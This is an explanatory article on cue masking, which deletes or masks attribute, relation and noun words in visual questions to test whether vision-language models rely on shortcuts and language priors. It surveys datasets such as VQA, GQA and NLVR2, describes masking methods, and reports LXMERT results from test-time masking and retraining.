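# Cue masking in visual question answering: removing words from questions to test whether vision-language models rely on shortcuts

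## What cue masking is and what it is meant to test

Cue masking tests how much of a question a vision-language model uses. A vision-language model takes an image and some text and returns an answer, a choice or a score. Researchers remove one kind of word from the questions, such as every adjective or every preposition, leave the images unchanged, and count how many more mistakes the model makes. The removed words are cues, meaning words or phrases that carry information about the answer. A cue class is a set of cues removed together, such as all the attributes or all the relations. If accuracy falls a lot, the model presumably needed the missing words. Researchers usually run the test because they suspect that the model relies on shortcuts instead, which may be the case if its accuracy barely falls.

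### The tasks and their scores

Most of the work uses visual question answering, or VQA. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined the task as answering a free-form question about an image, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", with both question and answer in ordinary language. People can disagree about an answer, for example over whether a wall is white or off-white, so the team collected ten human answers to each question and allowed partial credit. An answer scores min(*n*/3, 1), where *n* is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. An answer given by two people scores about 0.67, and one given by three or more scores 1. Accuracy is the average of these scores over the dataset. Exact matching is workable because 89% of the answers are a single word.

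In a related task, a model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset for this task, NLVR2, with sentences such as "There are two trains in total traveling in the same direction." The model answers True or False, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Each sentence appears with several photo pairs, so models can also be scored on consistency, a stricter measure that counts the share of sentences for which the model is right about every pair.

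Other studies use referring expressions, in which the model is given a phrase such as "giraffe with lowered head" and has to draw a box around the object it describes. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) adopts this measure from earlier work. A value above 0.5 counts as correct, which for two boxes of equal size means sharing more than two thirds of each box's area. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the three standard datasets, all built on the same collection of photographs. RefCOCO has short phrases that often give a position ("giraffe on left"), RefCOCOg has longer descriptions, and RefCOCO+ forbids location words, so its phrases lack that type of cue.

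### Shortcuts and language priors

None of these scores shows how a model reached its answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account of what can go wrong, defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual benchmarks but fails when conditions change. Its best-known example is a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass they stand on and fails when a cow is on a beach. When the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, recognizing grass works about as well as recognizing cows, so accuracy doesn't reveal which rule the classifier uses. For questions about images, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a dataset by correlation, without the reasoning the question asks for.

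The most familiar shortcut in VQA is the language prior, the tendency to give the answer that usually goes with certain question words, whatever the image shows. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the training set of VQA v2, a large dataset, for simple rules that predict the answer from words in the question and objects in the image. One rule answers "white" whenever the question contains "what", "color", "is" and "snow", in any order. Those four words occur together in 95 training questions, and the rule is right on 90.62% of them. On 92 held-out questions, it is right 95.65% of the time. Because the rule ignores the image, it fails when the question asks for the color of a pink snow suit.

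VQA v2 was itself designed to fix this problem. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that in the original VQA data, "tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" without looking at the image scored 87%. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the image, and people ask about a clock tower when they can see one. The team therefore had workers look for a second, similar image with a different answer to each question, so that a model given only the question must get one of the two wrong. Three leading models at the time, trained on the original data, scored six to seven points lower on the balanced data. But workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions (a banana that isn't yellow is hard to find, for example), and a model given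 only the question still scored 43% after training on the balanced set, compared with 48% after training on the original.

The snow rule is unusual because it uses only words. Dancette and colleagues extracted roughly 1.12 million rules, of which only about 50,000 use words alone and about a million combine words with objects in the image. For instance, if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, "tennis" is right in 98% of 667 training examples. The rule gives the wrong answer for a picture that contains a racket when the question asks what sport field is in the background and the correct answer is soccer. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) sorts such rules into nine types, according to whether they use the opening of the question ("what color"), a keyword ("banana", which suggests "yellow"), an object in the image,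 or some pairing of these.

To test whether models of the time followed such rules, Dancette and colleagues gathered the 63,298 validation questions on which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. UpDown, then a standard model, scored 63.5% on the full validation set but 33.9% on these questions. Some of that drop may be unrelated to shortcuts, since questions that defeat every rule have less common answers and are probably harder anyway. Stronger evidence comes from individual rules whose answers matched the model's on every example they covered, including those where the rule was wrong, although many of these rules covered only a handful of validation questions.

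Those figures come from older models, and results for newer ones are mixed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six benchmarks without any images. The models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses explain some of that accuracy, but hardly all of it. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six smaller open models on questions from 21 public datasets, and accuracy fell from 40–69% with the image to 5–9% without it. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't contradict each other, but they do show that no single figure describes how much vision-language models rely on language priors.

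An image can also cause a wrong answer by itself. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and leading models failed to detect it. Accuracy on counting tasks like this averaged 17.05% and rose by 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the backgrounds.

Why would training produce models that skip part of their input? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked this out for the image. Write *Q* for the question, *V* for the image and *A* for the answer. The best a model can do on the ordinary training loss is *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once question and image are known. The best that a model can do while ignoring the image is *H*(*A* | *Q*). Subtract one from the other:

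*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

The right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, this is close to zero, and training does little to penalize a model that ignores the image. This is plausible, since across the study's ten domains, at least one of five models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image.

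The same calculation applies to a word. Let *C* be a cue and *R* the rest of the question. Ignoring *C* raises a model's training loss by only *I*(*A*; *C* | *R*, *V*), so if "in the background" seldom changes the right answer in the training data, training puts little pressure on the model to use it. Removing the image would not reveal this problem, because a model that answers "tennis" on seeing a racket does use the image and would do badly without it, just as a careful reader would. Testing whether the model uses the rest of the question requires keeping the image and removing words.

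### Removing words from one question

Take an invented question: "What color is the small cup to the left of the laptop?" Suppose the photograph shows a small green cup and a large white cup to the left of a laptop, and a small red cup to its right. The answer is green. Deleting different cue classes gives these versions:

| Words removed | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | What color is the small cup to the left of the laptop? |
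| Attribute ("small") | What color is the cup to the left of the laptop? |
| Relation ("to the left of") | What color is the small cup the laptop? |
| Nouns ("color", "cup", "laptop") | What is the small to the left of the? |
| Everything except the nouns | color cup laptop |

("Left" is grammatically a noun here too, but the table treats "to the left of" as one relational phrase.) Some studies delete the words, as in the table, and others replace each word with a neutral placeholder. In this photograph, both modifiers are needed to identify the green cup. Without "small", the white cup also fits the question, and without the relation, the red cup does. A model that still answers "green" after masking has either guessed correctly or reached the answer some other way.

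One question proves nothing, so researchers compute an accuracy drop over many:

drop = *A*(original) − *A*(masked)

*A*(original) is the model's accuracy on the untouched questions, and *A*(masked) is its accuracy on the same questions, with the same images and correct answers, after the words are removed. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions like the one about the cup right. It gets 62 right without the attributes, a drop of 8 percentage points, and 67 without the relations, a drop of 3. Without the nouns it gets 24, a drop of 46, and with only the nouns it gets 55, a drop of 15. These results might suggest that the model relies mostly on nouns and makes little use of relations.

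The drop is a net figure, so the 3 points for relations could mean that three answers went from right to wrong and nothing else changed, or that nine went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, since 70 − 9 + 6 is also 67. *PragMatch* (2026), a benchmark on mismatches between text and image, measures the drop this way, as baseline accuracy minus average accuracy after masking. The drop is negative when a model does better on the altered items than on the originals. *PragMatch* treats this as a sign that the baseline score came more from a habit of favoring one response than from evidence in the input.

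If a word matters to the task and the model uses it, removing the word should lower accuracy, so if accuracy holds up, the model was probably not using it. In *Analyzing Compositionality of Visual Question Answering* (2019), Subramanian, Singh and Gardner describe removing a cue systematically across a dataset and checking whether performance changes significantly. The inference needs further assumptions, chiefly that the remaining words and the image are not enough to determine the answer, and that the broken wording does not itself cause the errors. Singla and colleagues, who reworded questions about a fixed set of images, similarly call the resulting drop "only suggestive" because the new questions might be harder.

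### GQA and NLVR2

Subramanian and colleagues ran their procedure on two datasets often used in this work. For one of them, *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) generated the questions by program. They began with scene graphs, structured descriptions of photographs that list the objects, give each about one to three attributes such as color or material, and link them by relations (actions, positions and comparisons). Software then combined the graphs for 113,000 images with 524 sentence patterns to make 22 million questions. When a noun alone might not identify one object, the software added a modifier, so "the bear" could become "the white bear" or "the animal behind the tree".

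Every GQA question comes with a record of the steps that lead to its answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the steps are to find the table, check that it is white, find the apple on it, and report the apple's color. The record is convenient for cue masking because it already marks "white" as an attribute and "on" as a relation.

Hudson and Manning also tried to weaken language priors in GQA. They sorted the questions into groups such as "apple-color" and reduced the share of the most common answers in each, which left a balanced set of 1.7 million questions. They deliberately kept some of the real-world skew, arguing that an educated guess is a legitimate strategy when there is nothing better to go on. The priors are therefore weaker but still present. A model given only the question got 41.1% right overall and 22.7% on open questions. The best model given both the image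 and the question in 2019 reached 54.1% overall, and people reached 89.3%.

For NLVR2, Suhr and colleagues showed people four pairs of similar photographs and asked them to write a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. The dataset has 107,292 examples made from 29,680 sentences. Each sentence appears with 3.6 photo pairs on average, generally with both True and False labels, so the sentence alone is almost no help in predicting the answer. A model trained only on the text scored 51.1% on the public test set, the same as always answering True. People score about 96%.

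NLVR2's language differs from GQA's in ways that affect what masking can show. In samples that Suhr and colleagues analyzed, 41% of NLVR2 sentences stated an exact number of things, and none of the GQA questions did. Spatial relations appeared in 49% of the NLVR2 sentences and 43% of the GQA questions. Removing prepositions therefore affects a similar share of both datasets, but it leaves the numbers in NLVR2 sentences, and a number is sometimes enough to decide between True and False.

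The best model in the original NLVR2 paper scored about 54%. LXMERT, a model pretrained on large numbers of images with matching text, later reached about 76%, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of multimodal benchmarks (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025). A model given only the sentence does no better than chance, so LXMERT must have been using the photographs. Subramanian and colleagues removed the prepositions and verbs from the sentences to test how much of each sentence LXMERT was using.

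## Choosing which words to remove and how to remove them

To remove relations from a question, researchers must first decide which words express them. Subramanian and colleagues chose words by part of speech, removing prepositions and verbs because these usually connect one thing in a photograph to another. The rule works for "the cup on the table" and "the man holding a racket". But it also removes "of" and "is" from "What kind of animal is this?", where neither word describes anything in the picture. It also leaves "taller" in "Is the boy taller than the girl?", although that adjective expresses the comparison.

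In a masking test, researchers define the cue class, find its words in each question, remove them, and check what remains. A choice at any of these four steps can change the accuracy drop even though the model stays the same.

### Defining the cue class

Researchers can also define a class of words by meaning. *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) takes its definitions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with crowdsourced descriptions. Objects are physical things in the image, such as a tiger or a carrot. Attributes are properties of objects, such as their color or whether they are upright. Relationships connect two objects through an action (the tiger is eating the carrot) or a position (the tiger is behind the carrot).

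The two kinds of definition differ most for nouns. Deleting every noun from "What color is the small cup to the left of the laptop?" removes "color", so nobody could tell what the question is about. Deleting only the objects leaves "What color is the small to the left of the?", which is still a question about color but no longer names the cup or the laptop. A researcher could call either test "noun masking", though a model might do much better on the second.

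Some schemes have no class for certain words. Bitton and colleagues have none for numbers, whereas *Text as Partial Constraint* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses attributes, relations and counts, and groups quantifiers such as "several" and "a pair of" with the numerals. In NLVR2, where many sentences state an exact number, a team that removes attributes has to specify whether "two" counts as an attribute. Other classes are too broad. In experiments on image captions, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) removed prepositions, conjunctions and articles together as "function words", so we can't tell from the result whether the loss came from removing "under" or "the".

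### Finding the words

Most datasets have no record like GQA's of the attributes and relations in each question, but some have scene graphs for their images, and a program can search the question for words that appear in the graph. Bitton and colleagues give the example "The rabbit is eating the orange carrot", for which the graph lists "rabbit" and "carrot" as objects, "orange" as an attribute and "eating" as a relationship. Because the graph records "orange" as a property of the carrot, the method doesn't mistake it for a fruit. The method misses words for things that the annotators left out or that the image doesn't contain, such as "tiger" in "Is there a tiger in the image?" when the photograph has no tiger.

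A part-of-speech tagger needs only the text. It labels each word as a noun, an adjective and so on from its context, so it can usually distinguish the color orange from the fruit. But even a correct label doesn't show what a word contributes to the question. "Wooden" is an adjective and "brick" in "brick wall" is a noun, though both name a material. "In" is a preposition in both "the cat in the box" and "the cat in this picture", but it describes a relation between two things in the scene only in the first phrase.

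Fixed word lists are easier to publish and always give the same result, but they don't account for context. "Orange" belongs on both a list of objects and a list of colors, so matching against the lists can't show which meaning a question uses.

Bitton and colleagues therefore combined part-of-speech tags with word lists. Under their rule, a word is an object if the tagger labels it a noun and it is on the list of Visual Genome objects. An attribute must be an adjective on the attribute list, and a relationship must be a preposition or verb on the relationship list. They tried the rule on LXMERT's pretraining text, a mixture of captions and questions. For 83% of the sentences, the image had a scene graph that could serve as the reference.

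| Class | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 89.89% | 97.39% |
| Attributes | 92.91% | 79.91% |
| Relationships | 86.42% | 96.88% |

Recall is the share of the reference words that the rule found. The accuracy figures are probably a little too low, because the comparison required an exact match. If a caption had "women" and the graph had "woman", a correct decision counted as an error. Recall would probably be lower on new photographs and questions, because the word lists come from the same family of annotations as the scene graphs.

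The rule missed a fifth of the attributes, perhaps because it selects only adjectives and so misses words like "brick". This is enough to distort a comparison between classes. Suppose every question contains one attribute and one relation, and removing either one lowers a model's score by 10 points. The rule removes 80% of the attributes and 97% of the relations, so if it misses words at random, the measured drops are about 8 and 9.7 points. The model would seem to rely more on relations, although it relies on both equally. Removing other words by mistake can instead make a drop too large.

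Tags and lists also don't show where a phrase begins and ends. A dependency parser, which links each word to the word it modifies, can identify "to the left of the laptop" as one phrase describing the cup. Researchers can then remove the whole phrase and keep a grammatical question, "What color is the small cup?", though they also lose the noun "laptop". Parsers make mistakes when a phrase could describe either of two things. In "the cup on the table next to the laptop", either the cup or the table could be next to the laptop. A parser also can't distinguish "in this picture", which is not a relation of interest, from "in the box", because both phrases modify their nouns in the same way.

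Yu and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose which words to remove. A language model can recognize "on top of" as one relation, whereas a tagger would label three separate words. Their prompt describes each class with examples and asks for exact pieces of the caption, as short as possible and without overlaps. An ordinary program then deletes those pieces, so the language model cannot reword the caption. They also turned off random sampling and stored the output so that every test would use the same pieces.

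This method can still select words that don't belong to the class, because exact copying only guarantees that they occur in the caption. Yu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this step to compare with those of Bitton and colleagues. The output format also omits the words' positions, so if the attribute "orange" is selected in "an orange cat next to an orange", the program could delete the fruit instead.

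### Removing the words

How words are removed matters as much as which words are removed. For example, the aim might be to remove the relation "on" from the question "What color is the small cup on the tray?" or, in the third row, to remove everything except the nouns.

| Operation | Result | What else changes | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | What color is the small cup the tray? | Word count, grammar, position of later words | The order of the nouns, which hints at a relation |
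| Placeholder | What color is the small cup [MASK] the tray? | An unusual symbol enters the question | The place and type of the missing word, sometimes its length |
| Keeping only one class | color cup tray | Word count, grammar and most positions | How the named things usually go together |
| Nonsense word | What color is the small cup vq the tray? | Spelling, and often the number of tokens | The place of the missing word |
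| Masking after encoding | The text stays whole, but the numbers representing "on" are blanked | Nothing in the wording | The word itself, through its neighbors |

(Tokens are the units, often pieces of words, into which a model divides text.)

Deleting a word disrupts the grammar of some questions more than others. The question above is still grammatical without "small", with no sign that a word is missing, but it is ungrammatical without "on". If performance drops more when relation words are deleted, the cause could therefore be the broken grammar rather than the lost information.

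People can repair the grammar as they delete words. For *Edit As You Wish* (2023), a dataset for editing descriptions of product videos, workers removed chosen attributes and could make minimal changes to other words to keep the sentence coherent. They could also remove an abstract attribute such as "Time and Seasons" by finding words like "spring" and "summer". But the new sentence may differ from the old one in more than the cue. A neutral rewrite, which replaces the revealing word with a vaguer reference, has a similar drawback but keeps the question answerable.

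Yu and colleagues allowed no rewriting. Their program only closes up spaces and removes stray commas and prepositions. When it removes a preposition after deleting an attribute or a number, it may also be removing a relation cue.

A placeholder keeps the later words in position, but how a model treats it depends on training. LXMERT and many other models of its time learned partly by masked language modeling, in which the model uses the image and the rest of the sentence to predict words hidden behind a special [MASK] token. The token has its own entry in the model's vocabulary, and the model learns in training that it marks a missing word. Most current chat models learn by predicting the next token instead. They generally have no such entry, so they receive the characters "[MASK]" as ordinary text, usually split into several tokens. A chat model may have learned from web pages that the characters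 stand for a blank, but it could also treat them as a redaction or as a request to supply the word. A row of underscores is an equally valid placeholder, and researchers who test chat models would benefit from trying more than one form.

Even for LXMERT, a heavily masked question, such as one with every noun masked, looks very different from most of the training text. Training masked each token with a probability of 15%, and Bitton and colleagues found that 36% of the sentences had no masked token.

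A model trained to fill gaps may also be able to predict the words that researchers remove. Given a photograph and the caption "A person performs a stunt jump on a [MASK]", LXMERT correctly ranked "motorcycle" first. Without the photograph, its top predictions were "building", "wall" and "beach". Across the validation data, the correct word was among its top five predictions for 76% of masked content words with the image and 56% without it. Bitton and colleagues also trained a version of LXMERT with the usual random masking, and its figures were 70% for attributes, 76% for objects and 89% for relationship words.

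There are fewer common prepositions than common nouns, so five guesses are more likely to include a missing relationship word than a missing noun. Still, these figures leave two possible explanations when accuracy barely falls after a placeholder replaces a preposition. The model may have ignored the preposition in the original question, or it may have inferred it from the image and the other words. The number of placeholders can help the model infer the missing word. Bitton and colleagues used one [MASK] for each piece of a word, so "eating", which they show split into "eat" and "ing", became two [MASK]s.

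Deleting a word, unlike masking it, doesn't explicitly signal a gap to fill, and LXMERT's performance drops by different amounts under the two operations. But deletion isn't neutral either, because it changes the question's grammar and the positions of the words that follow.

The results of Waseda and colleagues suggest that keeping only one class of words is not simply the reverse of removing one. They trained CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, to resist adversarial images, which are altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to cause wrong answers. Captions guided the training, and the team repeated it with edited captions. Average accuracy on adversarial images from 16 other datasets was 25.8% with full captions, 24.3% without adjectives and adverbs, and 23.2% without nouns. It was 25.6% with only nouns, even though this also removes adjectives and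 adverbs.

The nouns-only captions did better than captions that lacked only adjectives and adverbs, even though they lacked those words too. The 1.3-point gap may be noise, since the team tested 1,000 images per dataset, and the edits were to training captions, not test questions. Still, the pattern is a reason not to estimate the effect of keeping one word class by adding up the effects of removing the others.

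### How much the operation changes the result

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also mask a word after the text encoder has processed it. The encoder turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the tokens around it. In "not a good film", the numbers for "good" already reflect the "not", so blanking the numbers for "not" doesn't remove its influence on the other tokens.

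Work on a different task shows the size of this leak. In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026) used text, sound and picture to predict whether speakers in online videos were expressing negative, neutral or positive sentiment. For each clip they damaged one, two or all three inputs, and each damaged input lost 40% of its positions in one continuous stretch. They first masked the text after encoding it. Then they deleted the same stretches of text before encoding the rest, and kept the damage to sound and picture unchanged.

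The researchers scored the model by macro-F1, which averages performance over the three classes and runs from 0 to 1. On 728 validation clips, the model scored 0.634 with complete inputs, 0.639 with words masked after encoding, and 0.607 with the same words deleted before encoding. The researchers would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether losing those words hurt the model, depending on when they removed them.

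Some of that gap may have other causes. Kong and colleagues chose the model's settings partly by its score on these same clips with masking after encoding, which would favor that condition. Their deletions could also split a word in two, and a fragment may confuse a model more than a clean gap. Even so, the encoding of a neighboring word can still carry information about a word that the test is supposed to withhold, so the safe order for cue masking is to edit the text before encoding it.

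Nonsense text avoids this leak, because the original word never reaches the model. Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, tested it on models that control a simulated robot arm. The instructions mixed words with pictures of objects, as in "Put the [picture of a letter] on the [picture of a tray]". The team removed the language in several ways:

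- In the random-letter version, they replaced every letter with a random one and shuffled the words. The number of words stayed at 12.9 on average, but the number of tokens rose from 20.2 to 49.7, because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks unfamiliar strings into small pieces.
- In the random-token version, they replaced each token with another from the vocabulary. The number of tokens stayed at 20.2, while the number of words rose to 15.2.
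- In a third version, they masked all the language tokens and left the pictures.
- In a fourth, they masked the whole instruction, pictures included.

They compared four model designs. Each divided the scene into either objects or a grid of patches, then combined it with the instruction either through cross-attention, a mechanism that links two inputs, or by joining the two into one sequence. The table gives success rates on the easiest level, where only the objects' positions were new.

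| Design | Original | Random tokens | Random letters | Language masked | Everything masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, objects | 82.7% | 56.7% | 50.8% | 36.3% | 52.4% |
| Cross-attention, patches | 63.9% | 45.2% | 46.7% | 26.3% | 26.5% |
| Joined, objects | 80.4% | 56.7% | 44.8% | 39.0% | 30.9% |
| Joined, patches | 67.1% | 45.9% | 44.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |

The first design's score drops by 26 points when the language is replaced with random tokens, 32 when it is replaced with random letters, and 46 when it is masked. None of the three versions leaves any useful language, so the gaps between them must come from some other difference in the input. Parekh and colleagues suggest that masking did more harm than nonsense because every instruction began with words, and the models may struggle with a sequence that doesn't. This might also explain why the first design did better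 with no instruction than with the pictures alone, although the other three designs show little or no such advantage.

They suggest that random letters do extra harm because the models cope badly with longer sequences. Length can't fully explain the difference, because on tasks that were new to the models, the first design succeeded more often with random letters (33.8%) than with random tokens (22.9%).

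The scoring rule also affected the results. The models could take up to ten actions and recover from mistakes, so some of their success without instructions came from trial and error. When the team allowed no mistakes, success with everything masked fell from 30.9% to 7.0% for the joined design with objects, but only from 52.4% to 45.2% for the cross-attention design with objects. These were small models built for robots, and their figures don't apply to current chat models, but the experiment shows that a masking test can produce very different drops while withholding the same information.

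### Removing words by degrees

Most tests remove a cue class completely. Yu and colleagues instead deleted 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the attribute, relation or count tokens in a caption. Testing several levels can show whether accuracy falls steadily or holds up until few cues remain, whereas complete removal shows only the total drop.

In their image retrieval task, a model received a caption from COCO or Flickr30K, two standard photo collections, and ranked the images by how well they matched it. The team recorded how often the right image came first and how closely the model's confidence matched its success rate. They compared ordinary CLIP-style models with their own, which they trained to rely on what several captions of an image have in common. As the team deleted more of each caption, their model lost less retrieval accuracy than the others, and its confidence stayed closer to its success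 rate. Its accuracy advantage was clearest when they deleted many of the relations and counts.

Part of that advantage may come from training on similar captions. For training images with only one caption, Yu and colleagues made extra captions by dropping colors, numbers and other details, which is close to what the test does. Shortened captions should be more familiar to a model trained on them, whether or not it interprets the remaining words better.

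The percentages also need care. The program deletes randomly chosen pieces until it reaches the target share, and if a caption has too few words of the class, it deletes them all. Suppose each cue is a single token. The rule then removes the following numbers of words:

| Cue words in the caption | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
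| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

When attributes are removed in graded steps, a caption with only one attribute loses it at every level, so the "10%" condition removes 100% of its attributes. Questions are often shorter than captions, so most levels would be identical for them. Graded removal suits long texts, and researchers should report the share they actually removed next to the target. It also helps to draw one random deletion order for each text and follow it at every level. Each level then removes everything the previous one did, and the curve doesn't depend on which words happened to be removed at each level.

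### Checking and recording the test

The last step is to read a sample of the masked questions next to the originals, which catches errors that no summary figure would show. For example, deleting the attributes from "Is the cup red or blue?" leaves "Is the cup or?", which has lost its answer options as well as a cue. In a multiple-choice test, masking can also remove too little, because a word deleted from the question may still appear in the options.

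Researchers also need to count the questions that changed. If only 40 of 100 questions contain a relation, an overall drop of 3 points is a drop of 7.5 points among the questions that changed. A model that behaves the same way would show a larger overall drop on a dataset where more questions contain a relation.

The specification below lists what another team would need to repeat a test. The right-hand column gives example entries for an invented test of relations in GQA.

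| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Dataset, version, split, and how many questions contain the cue | Balanced GQA validation questions with at least one relation; separate results for all questions |
| Cue class | Definition, with difficult cases | Actions, positions and comparisons between two things in the image; "in this picture" excluded |
| Finder | Program and version, with word lists or the full prompt | GQA's recorded steps, matched to the wording by a published script |
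| Finder errors | Words missed and words wrongly removed, in a hand-checked sample | Two people check 200 questions |
| Operation | Exact edit, made before the text is encoded | Deletion; a second run with one row of underscores per phrase |
| Cleanup | Every further change to the text | Double spaces closed up, nothing else |
| Amount | Target share, actual share and random seed | All relation words; no random choice |
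| Answer options | Whether the edit also applies to them | Questions that offer two relations to choose from are left out |
| Model | Exact version, surrounding instructions, settings and scoring rule | The same instructions for original and masked questions; exact-match scoring |
| Released files | Material for checking individual cases | Both versions of every question, with the model's answer to each |

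## Masking at test time and retraining on masked questions

In test-time masking, a model trained on ordinary questions answers questions with words removed. In masked retraining, a fresh copy of the model is both trained and tested on masked questions. Removing the same words can lower accuracy by very different amounts under the two designs. Test-time masking measures how much one trained model relies on the words, whereas masked retraining measures how much the dataset requires them, meaning how well a model can do after training without them.

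### Reliance and requirement

If every question in a dataset identifies a cup by both size and position, as in "What color is the small cup to the left of the laptop?", and either one is always enough, a model might learn to use position alone. It would then fail if researchers deleted the position phrases at test time. A copy trained on questions without those phrases would learn to use size and be just as accurate. The original model therefore relies on position, although the dataset doesn't require it.

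Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, drew this distinction for methods that score how much each input contributes to a prediction. They trained a model to predict whether people would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not their body mass index. A method that varies each input independently of the others therefore gives body mass index no importance. A method that follows the correlations in the data gives it some, because it is correlated with inputs the model has. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model did, whereas a biologist usually cares more about the data. Varying inputs independently can test the model on combinations that never occur, and test-time masking has the same drawback when it produces broken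 questions.

For masked retraining, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, provide a formal version. Let *V* be a family of models, such as all the versions of one network that training could produce. Let *X* be the input and *Y* the answer, and write *f*[*X*](*Y*) for the probability that a model *f* gives to the right answer. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*) that any of its members can reach:

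*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*)

*H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the same quantity when the input is empty. The usable information is the difference:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Researchers measure how much information survives an edit, such as deleting every preposition, by training a model on the edited inputs and calculating the same difference. The result depends on the family of models. If no model in the family can use prepositions, deleting them does not reduce the measured information, even if a person would need them to answer the question.

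Ethayarajh and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. After they shuffled the words, the inputs still held 92–95% of the information that BERT, a widely used language model, could use to predict each type of answer. So BERT barely needs word order for SNLI, though a BERT trained on ordinary sentences might still rely on it. To measure the effect of single words, they deleted each word at test time and kept the same trained model, because retraining would have required a new model for every word.

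Sometimes test-time masking is enough to answer both questions. If a model trained on ordinary questions gets 72% on masked ones, 72% is attainable without the missing words, and a retrained copy should do at least as well unless its training goes badly. A small test-time drop therefore shows that this kind of model hardly needs the missing words for this dataset. Retraining is informative mainly when the drop is large.

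| Drop at test time | Drop after retraining | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The model makes little use of the words, or infers them from the rest |
| Large | Small | The model used words that other information can replace, or the masked wording confused it |
| Large | Large | This kind of model finds no substitute for the words |

### LXMERT on GQA and NLVR2

Subramanian and colleagues used both designs. For each dataset, they fine-tuned three copies of LXMERT, a pretrained model, by training it further on the task: one copy on the original text, one on text with a mask in place of every preposition and verb, and one on text with those words deleted. They then tested each copy on all three kinds of text. To find the words, they used the language-processing program spaCy, with its parser for prepositions and its part-of-speech tagger for verbs. They also raised LXMERT's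 limit of 20 tokens per sentence to fit the longest sentences. Under the old limit, deleting words early in a long sentence could have made room for words at the end that would otherwise have been cut off.

These are the accuracies on GQA's validation questions:

| GQA: training text | Tested on original | Tested on masked | Tested on deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.7% | 55.5% | 50.6% |
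| Masked | 59.5% | 58.4% | 52.5% |
| Deleted | 59.5% | 56.4% | 57.7% |

Deleting prepositions and verbs only at test time lowers accuracy from 59.7% to 50.6%, a drop of 9.1 points. The model trained on questions with these words deleted gets 57.7% on the same shortened questions. Retraining therefore recovers 7.1 of the 9.1 points, and only the remaining 2.0 are due to the missing words themselves. Replacing the words with placeholders lowers accuracy less, by 4.2 points at test time, and retraining recovers 2.9 of those points.

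Some of the 9.1 points may have little to do with relations. Deleting the verb from "Is the apple red?" leaves "the apple red?", which no longer begins like a yes-or-no question. A model could easily learn in training that a question without "what" or "which" usually has a yes-or-no answer.

The version fine-tuned on text without prepositions or verbs also gets 59.5% on the original questions, almost the same as the ordinary version. It may have learned to use these words in pretraining, which included captions and questions with ordinary grammar. Or perhaps the words add so little to LXMERT's accuracy on GQA that it can score this well without using them.

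For NLVR2, each cell gives accuracy, then consistency, the share of sentences for which the model is right about every photo pair.

| NLVR2: training text | Tested on original | Tested on masked | Tested on deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% / 40.6% | 73.2% / 38.7% | 71.9% / 36.5% |
| Masked | 73.8% / 39.6% | 73.2% / 38.3% | 72.6% / 37.8% |
| Deleted | 73.4% / 38.7% | 71.1% / 35.1% | 73.1% / 38.6% |

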